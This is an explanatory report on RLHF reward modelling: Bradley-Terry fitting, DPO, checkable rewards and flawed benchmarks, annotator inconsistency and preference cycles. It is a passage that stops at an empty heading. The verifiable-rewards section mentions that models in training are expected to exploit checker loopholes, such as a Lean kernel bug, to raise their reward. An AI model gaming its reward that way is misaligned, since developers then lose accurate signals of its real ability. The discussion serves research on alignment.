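# Whether reward models trained on human comparisons give access to true rewards in language-model alignment

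## How language models are trained from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Before RLHF, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. That skill alone does not make it follow instructions or avoid giving harmful advice. Nobody has a formula for how well an answer does these things, but people can say which of two answers to the same prompt is better. RLHF uses many of these choices to learn a numerical score for answers, called the reward, and then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. This report is about whether that score gives access to the true reward, the quantity developers want training to increase.

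*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method, training simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text. OpenAI then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Developers now also train models on rewards that a program can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or a passing software test. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, preferences remain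 the tool for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which explanation is clearer.

### Collecting the choices

Training usually begins with demonstrations. For InstructGPT, people wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model serves as the reference policy. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces response y to prompt x.

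The developers next sample two responses to one prompt and ask an annotator which is better. The dataset stores the prompt, the winner and the loser. In practice annotators often judge more than two responses at a time, so that they read the prompt only once for several comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking.

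Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for absolute scores early on, but found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons also appeared to be almost as useful as scores. However, a simple comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. Some interfaces do ask for this, including one with an eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

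The choices are also noisy. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Any method that extracts a reward from such data therefore needs a theory of how the same reward can lead to different choices.

### Fitting a reward model

The usual theory is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which analysts have long used to rank sports teams. It gives each response a reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

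P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The link function σ, which converts a difference in reward into a probability, is the sigmoid, or logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73.1% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95.3% chance. The reward difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks y over y′. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

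A reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers often build it from a copy of the language model by replacing the last layer. They then choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons, with y as the winner and y′ as the loser:

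loss = −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point lower, so training pushes the two scores towards the right order. If 1,000 annotators judge the same pair and 731 choose y, the loss over those judgments is lowest when y scores 1 point higher, because a gap of 1 predicts that split. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often annotators disagree, since a single judgment shows only which response should score higher.

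In practice, though, nobody collects 1,000 judgments per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public contest with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or over 26,000 per model on average. That is enough to estimate a separate score for each model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to infer its reward from its resemblance to other responses. The network must do the same for responses that no annotator has read.

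Sun and colleagues also derive the formula from a set of assumptions. Each response has a fixed utility, which each annotator perceives with a personal bias, and the annotator picks the response that looks better to them. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If it follows a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model, which has a different link function. Because the derivation assumes that a fixed utility exists, fitting the model does not test whether one does.

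The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

In a test with five groups of annotators, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in those groups with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of the group left out with 69.6%. That is close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with one another, and it is good evidence that the models had learned something general about these people's choices. It is much weaker evidence that the sizes of the gaps between rewards are right.

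### Optimising the policy

With the reward model in hand, the developers let the language model write responses, score them, and adjust it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They do not maximise the score alone. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over the responses that the policy π generates. The second uses the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Most of the early work maximised the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly makes small updates using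 fresh samples.

The penalty is used mainly because the reward model was trained on responses typical of the reference policy, and its scores are less reliable on other kinds of text. If a policy is optimised too far against those scores, the learned reward keeps rising but the true reward does not, a problem called overoptimisation. The penalty also preserves variety in the responses. For Ziegler and colleagues, it was part of the task itself, because their annotators judged only the style of a passage and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

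This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to new use:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For any single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the policy on the right-hand side of the formula. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π equals that policy. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy, reweighted in favour of responses with high rewards.

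The optimal policy depends strongly on β. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, then at β = 1 the optimal policy produces the better one 73.1% of the time, which is also how often annotators choose it under the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0.1, it produces the better one 99.995% of the time. A small β also amplifies errors in the reward model, so a reward model that looks accurate at predicting choices can still badly distort the policy. For example, if it assigns rewards that differ by 0.5 to two equally good responses, its prediction of annotators' choices is off by only 12 percentage points, but at β = 0.1 the error multiplies the policy's odds of producing the favoured response by about 148.

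### Dropping the separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model as a separate network. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

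loss = −log σ(β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)))

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the recorded comparisons, without sampling new responses during training. The quantity β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) serves as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. It is high when training has made a response much more likely than it was under the reference model, π_ref. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

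DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, identify two approximations in standard RLHF. It replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each response, and it relies on a reward model to generalise to responses outside its training data. They say DPO removes the second approximation and keeps the first. This slightly overstates what DPO removes. DPO has no separate reward model to introduce errors, but the policy itself still has to generalise from a finite set of comparisons to responses that nobody has compared.

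Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies if the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward and the language model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. DPO can do better when only the reward model is not flexible enough, and RLHF can do better when only the language model is not. They assume that a true reward exists and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

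### Assumed, estimated and observed rewards

A second line of research, older than RLHF for language models, also studies learning from comparisons. In an ordinary bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one option and receives a numerical reward for it. In a dueling bandit problem, it picks two options and learns only which one won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys research on this problem. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the training of language models fits this description, with the prompt as the context, two responses as the options and the annotator as the judge.

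Critics of dueling bandit methods object that these methods need rewards that nobody can observe in practice. The opposite view is that a reward model supplies the true reward. Assessing these views requires distinguishing three ways a method can relate to a reward.

An assumed reward is one that, according to a theory, underlies people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume that preferences come from a latent reward "which we do not have access to". This assumption restricts which patterns of choice can occur, and it may be false.

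An estimated reward is a reward inferred from choices. The reward model and DPO's implicit reward are both estimates of this kind. Anyone with the network can compute the estimate for any response, so it is easy to forget that the value is inferred.

An observed reward is one whose values the algorithm receives, as when a program playing an Atari game reads the score. Christiano and colleagues gave their learning algorithm comparisons instead of the scores, which they kept to check the results. In a similar experiment with text, Ziegler and colleagues took the output of a sentiment classifier as the true reward and simulated an annotator who always picked the text with the higher output. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the trained policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's output. This is evidence that comparisons can recover a reward when one exists by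 construction and the annotator never errs. With human annotators, there is no hidden score to check against.

A single paper can involve more than one of these relations. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) assumes that a reward function exists and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Its algorithm estimates the function from the comparisons by maximum likelihood and never receives the reward of any single option. The paper evaluates the algorithm by its regret, which is the total shortfall in assumed reward between its picks and the best option. The regret appears in the mathematical analysis, and the algorithm does not need it to run.

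In the last stage of RLHF, PPO receives a number for every response, as in an ordinary bandit problem, which is why Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit environment. But the number comes from the reward model, so it is an estimate. Liu and colleagues label the reward term in their version of the objective as an estimate of the annotator's implicit reward.

Much of the dispute over true rewards comes from confusing these relations. The definition of regret can include a reward that the algorithm cannot observe, and PPO can collect a reward for every response without the training having access to what people value.

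## When a true reward exists

Researchers use the phrase "true reward" for five different things, and each needs something different in order to exist.

| What "true reward" can mean | What it needs in order to exist |
|---|---|
| A checkable outcome, such as a passing test | A procedure that gives a verdict on every output |
| One person's utility | Preferences consistent enough for a single number per option to represent them |
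| A population's average utility | A utility for each person, and a common scale for adding them up |
| A gold reward model | An experimenter who decides to treat its scores as the truth |
| The parameter that best predicts choices | A set of recorded choices and a formula to fit to them |

A gold reward model is a fixed reward model that stands in for human annotators in an experiment, so its scores are the true rewards by definition. When annotators compare two responses, y and y′, a best-predicting parameter also exists unless one response wins every time, in which case the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows and no finite gap is best. But this parameter may not reflect what annotators value. If 65% of them pick y only because the interface shows it first, the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices best with a reward gap of log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, in favour of y, although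 nobody thinks y is better. A proof that an algorithm converges to the best-predicting parameter is therefore no evidence that it converges to anyone's utility.

When people say that a true reward exists and can be found, they usually mean either a checkable outcome or an individual's utility, so both need a closer look.

### Outcomes a program can check

When the task is to prove a theorem in a formal language or repair a piece of software, a program can check every output. Developers call training on the results of these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and these rewards are observed. But the developers want a proof of the theorem they had in mind, or software that works, and the checker may test for something slightly different.

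Formal proof is the most favourable case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, checks every step. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody first has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. Many may be harmless, or duplicates because the versions overlap, but 398 came with a mechanical demonstration of a defect, such as a counterexample to the statement.

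A small error can make a formal statement false, as happened with a problem from the 2017 Putnam competition. The problem gives a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, with f(2/3) = 3/2, and asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version in PutnamBench, a benchmark of such problems, contains the expression "f 1/2", which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. The series for f(1) diverges, Lean assigns a divergent sum the value 0, and 0 is rational, so the formal statement is false. The AI proving system in *Maestro* (2026) disproved this statement and 21 others in the benchmark, most of them false because of similar errors. A model trained to prove the faulty version would never earn the reward, even if it could solve the original problem.

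Errors can also make a problem too easy. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof passed. Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One benchmark asks for a proof of a general solution to x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but the stated solution has two variables swapped, an error that translating the problem into Lean cannot fix.

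The checking software has also had bugs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three supposed successes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a flaw in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a properly checked proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, including a false one. Exploiting that bug took deliberate effort, so it gives little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. It is more worrying in training, where Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models to find any loophole that raises their reward. Still, a Lean verdict on a carefully translated statement is about as close as an observed reward comes to the developers' goal. A person can check the translation by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

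The gap is wider in software, where tests cover only some of what a program should do. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 coding problems from open-source projects, and a model has to fix a reported issue and pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

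One of the problems is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails unless it happens to use that name. Tests like this can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved a problem whose tests required an unmentioned parameter, edit_only, partly because it remembered the project's history. The model noted in its written reasoning that a later release of the software had introduced the parameter.

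OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often fail, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. The figure is still striking because the 500 problems had already passed a review in which three experts checked each of 1,699 candidates for these same faults.

Tests also pass code that people would reject. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. They objected to some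 changes because of style, and to others because the code broke something else or did not fix the issue.

METR also looked for the opposite error, in which maintainers would have accepted a patch that failed the tests, and found it in only one of 27 issues. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's audit because the two counts measure different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, among problems that a strong model kept failing. METR would not have counted a patch that failed an unfair test but was also wrong.

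OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

These benchmarks measure models, but developers build training rewards from the same kinds of tests. They also use checks to produce comparisons without annotators. In Lambert's example, a model describes the ocean twice, once with an instruction to write only in lowercase and once without it. A program then labels the lowercase response as better. The label correctly shows which response follows the instruction, but it doesn't show which description a reader would prefer.

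### One person's utility

The usual argument for treating a person's preferences as a reward is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from the 1940s. Lambert calls it the result on which RLHF leans to justify fitting a single number. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. A policy is a lottery in this sense, because it produces various responses to a prompt with various probabilities, and a single response is a lottery with only one outcome. The theorem has four axioms:

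- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. This rules out options that the person cannot compare. Someone might be unable to rank a kind answer against a frank one and yet deny that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
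- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities. A person violates it by refusing any chance of dangerous advice, however tiny, in return for a better-written answer.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains so after mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion. This rules out rankings that depend on what the two options have in common.

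The axiom people most famously break is independence. Many prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into both options, so the axiom requires the same answer both times.

If someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, so a·u + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b. Once the zero point and unit are chosen, the person's preferences between lotteries determine all the other utilities. For example, suppose the best of three answers has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If the person finds the middle answer exactly as good as an 80% chance of the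 best and a 20% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.8.

RLHF depends on the sizes of these gaps because it maximises an average. Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite set of responses, and any numbers in the right order represent that ranking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the order is not enough. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. A person who always picks the better outcome will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action earns −0.5 on average if the win is worth 9 and +0.5 if it is worth 11, so these choices do not show whether to take it.

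Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives the sizes of utility gaps from preferences between gambles, but annotators in RLHF compare only single responses. The Bradley-Terry model instead infers the sizes of reward gaps from how often annotators choose each response, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two scales agree. If a person is certain that one answer is slightly better than another and picks it every time, the model will fit a very large reward gap even though the utility gap is small.

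Lambert argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can run in cycles and cover many dimensions at once. Of these, only cycles directly violate an axiom. Preferences that drift can still satisfy all four axioms at any given time, even though the utility function changes. Someone who cares about accuracy, tone and length may still be able to trade them off on one scale. Drift and framing undermine a separate assumption, that an annotator's choice reflects a preference that existed before the question and will outlast it.

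### Whether choices report stable preferences

Survey researchers have doubted that assumption for sixty years. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but gave an answer anyway, which researchers call a non-attitude. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. These preferences shift with the wording of the question. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate.

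Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that much of the data behind RLHF has the same weaknesses. They examined two datasets of scores out of 100. People scored language models' responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of closely related items that the same person had scored, and they called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. Inconsistent pairs made up 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because the researchers themselves judged the prompts in 392 of the 673 pairs to differ in harmfulness.

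PluriHarms allows a cleaner check because it includes 281 pairs of scores for prompts that meant the same thing in different words. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these pairs and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The scores cover only three pairs of prompts, so they are a poor guide to how often wording matters in general.

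Some people in PRISM scored the identical exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these cases in which the scores were at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one in which an annotator scored a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those, an annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one time and evasive at another. The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these proportions describe kinds of inconsistency but don't measure how common it is. The classification also relies on a judgment about which topics people could have real views on.

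In PluriHarms, inconsistency did not average out over many annotators. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. Leaving the most inconsistent annotators out of small samples, of the kind common in RLHF, flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract presents the 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings caused by filtering, but the experiment reports a difference between two groups. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping one would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

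It is also unclear whether the filtered labels are better. A person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points, so part of the link between consistency and severity could come from the scale. Filtering may also exclude people who are simply more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves the reward model that developers then train. They also warn that consistency checks can't detect when annotators interpret a criterion differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still be perfectly consistent.

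Both datasets consist of scores, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons, which people may make more reliably. There is little direct evidence about repeated comparisons, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The 95% confidence interval for overall agreement is about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the choices coming from only ten people.

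A perfectly stable preference can produce an agreement rate of only 68%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who favours y picks it with probability p each time, so two independent choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. The retest therefore cannot distinguish people with fixed utilities and unsteady judgment from people who form a new preference each time. In both cases, a single choice is weak evidence of what someone will choose three days later.

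Ghafouri and colleagues grant that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other, and that many RLHF tasks are of this kind. Annotators will usually prefer an answer that addresses the question to one that misreads it, whatever the day or the wording. They also allow that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. But they worry that training applies the same formula to choices made with no preference at all, and to choices driven by surface features such as wording or the order of presentation.

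Random choices by annotators pull every win rate towards 50%. If a response would win 80% of considered choices but 30% of annotators answer at random, it wins 71% of the time, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. The better response still gets the higher reward, but the sizes of the gaps become unreliable if annotators answer at random more often for some prompts than for others. This affects the optimised policy, which depends on those sizes.

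Systematic effects are worse, because more data does not remove them. Developers can cancel an effect of position by randomising which response appears first. They cannot randomise away a liking for length or confident wording, because these belong to the response itself. A reward model fitted to such choices will therefore give long and confident responses high scores. It is also debatable whether a liking for confident wording is an error or part of what the annotator values, and this cannot be determined from the choices alone.

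### Whether people compare summed reward or regret

Even a person with a fixed utility needs some rule for turning it into a choice. Researchers disagree about which rule people use to compare clips of behaviour, such as the short robot videos that Christiano and colleagues showed to people. Each action in a clip earns its own reward, and most researchers assume that people compare the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available. Regret in this sense is a property of the clip being judged, unlike a bandit algorithm's regret, which is a property of the learner.

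Let V(s) be the greatest total reward that anyone could still earn from situation s onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret model is:

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Suppose a van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a destination five steps away, so V(start) = −5. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one people prefer. But the first clip ends three steps from the destination, where V(end) = −3, and has a regret of 0. The second ends seven steps away, where V(end) = −7, and has a regret of 4. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

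Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models on 1,812 choices from 50 people who watched a delivery van cross a grid of roads, coins and obstacles. They taught the participants the rewards as dollar amounts, so the reward behind the choices was known. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, although neither model came close to predicting them all. Rewards learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when choices were scarce, but with larger samples both models did so every time.

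The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which becomes less plausible as tasks get harder to judge. It is also more complicated to fit than summed reward, because it requires working out the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried training people to follow the formula instead of changing it. They taught one group to calculate summed reward and another to calculate regret, with a third group as a control. Each group had ten people, who judged 50 pairs of clips from the delivery game. Both kinds of training brought people's choices closer to the rule they had been taught. The rewards learned from those choices were better after training in regret, but comparatively poor after training in summed reward.

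Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then taught the rules in the delivery game and collected choices in a different game, about a spaceship. Training in summed reward carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired participants, who reported more trouble concentrating.

The researchers had taught every group the same rewards, so the experiment shows that people can express one reward through different choices, depending on their instructions. Anyone who infers a reward from choices is therefore also guessing the rule that produced them. The purpose annotators have in mind can matter too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to instil norms they thought it should have.

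For a language model that gives a single response, the two rules are equivalent. The two responses being compared start from the same prompt, and no further reward follows either of them, so V(end) = 0. The regret of a response is therefore V(x) − r(x, y). Subtracting one regret from the other cancels V(x) and leaves the difference in reward, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The same dispute arises when annotators compare unfinished conversations or parts of an AI agent's work. One agent may have carefully located a fault in a program, while another guessed at a fix and happened to pass the first test. An annotator could reasonably favour the first for its better decisions or the second for its result so far. A reward model fitted with the wrong assumption about how annotators choose would credit the wrong actions.

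## When choices can be represented by a reward

Nobody can directly observe which rule annotators follow, but their choices alone can rule out some rewards. Suppose developers knew, for every pair of responses to a prompt, what share of annotators would choose each one. They might require only that the reward be higher for the response the majority prefers. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the difference between the two rewards to equal the log-odds of the choice, so the rewards must reproduce the exact percentages. For some patterns of choice, a reward can meet the first requirement but not the second, and for others no reward can meet either.

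### Matching every majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can match the majority preference on every pair if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, a loop such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They assume that no pair splits exactly 50–50. They allow any link function, so if there is a cycle, no reward of any form can match all the majority preferences.

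A cycle rules out a reward because the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If there is no cycle, each response's reward can be the number of other responses it beats. When A beats B, A must also beat everything that B beats, because otherwise some third response would complete a cycle. A therefore has at least one more win than B.

Every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so developers would only need to check triples. For example, in a cycle of four, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

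A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. In Condorcet's example, a third of the population ranks the options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) points out, for language models that act as judges, that a single judge who weighs several qualities can produce the same pattern. If the three rankings are for accuracy, clarity and warmth, a judge who picks whichever response wins on two of the three will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

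### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three annotators each rank the same responses independently and without ties, and every ranking is equally likely. For n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The theorem gives no values for the constants, but a count shows why more responses lead to more cycles. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 combinations, and 12 of these, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so if all rankings are equally likely, they contain 6.7 cycles on average.

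The assumption that all rankings are equally likely is implausible, since nearly everyone would rank a relevant answer above gibberish. A second theorem therefore uses the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator chooses a favourite, with each response's probability proportional to its weight, then chooses the next from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the bound has the same form, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

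Under the Luce model, a random annotator ranks y above y′ with probability λ / (λ + λ′), where λ and λ′ are the weights of y and y′. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λ as the reward, so the population's overall preferences contain no cycles, and the reward reproduces the percentage of annotators who prefer y to y′ for every pair. Liu, Long and colleagues' conclusion that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences therefore doesn't follow from the Luce model.

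The cycles come from taking the majority of a small panel. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, the population prefers the first to the second 66.7% of the time, the second to the third 66.7% of the time, and the first to the third 80% of the time. The majority votes of three annotators drawn from this population still form a cycle 2.5% of the time, and this chance falls towards zero as the panel grows. Adding responses while keeping the panel fixed makes cycles more likely, because more responses then have nearly equal weights and a few votes cannot determine their order.

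In RLHF, each annotator normally judges a small part of the data, and the reward model pools their choices. It therefore estimates something closer to the percentage of the population that prefers one response to another. The theorem is a good reason not to treat the majority votes of a three-person panel as a ranking of many responses, but it is much weaker evidence against reward models.

The assumption that every annotator has a strict ranking matters less. Liu, Long and colleagues argue that their case is stronger because real people are less consistent than this. Systematic inconsistency, such as that of the judge who weighs three qualities, does strengthen it. But random errors that are equally common for both responses in a pair never reverse a majority.

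The population itself can have a cycle only if it contains groups with conflicting rankings, like Condorcet's three. When Liu, Long and colleagues divided a simulated population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. This figure doesn't estimate how often real people's preferences form cycles, because real populations aren't divided among rankings at random.

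A cycle can also be harmless. In another of their examples, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but a fourth response, D, beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. This makes D the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each alternative. No reward matches all six majorities, but a reward can still rank D first.

### How often cycles occur

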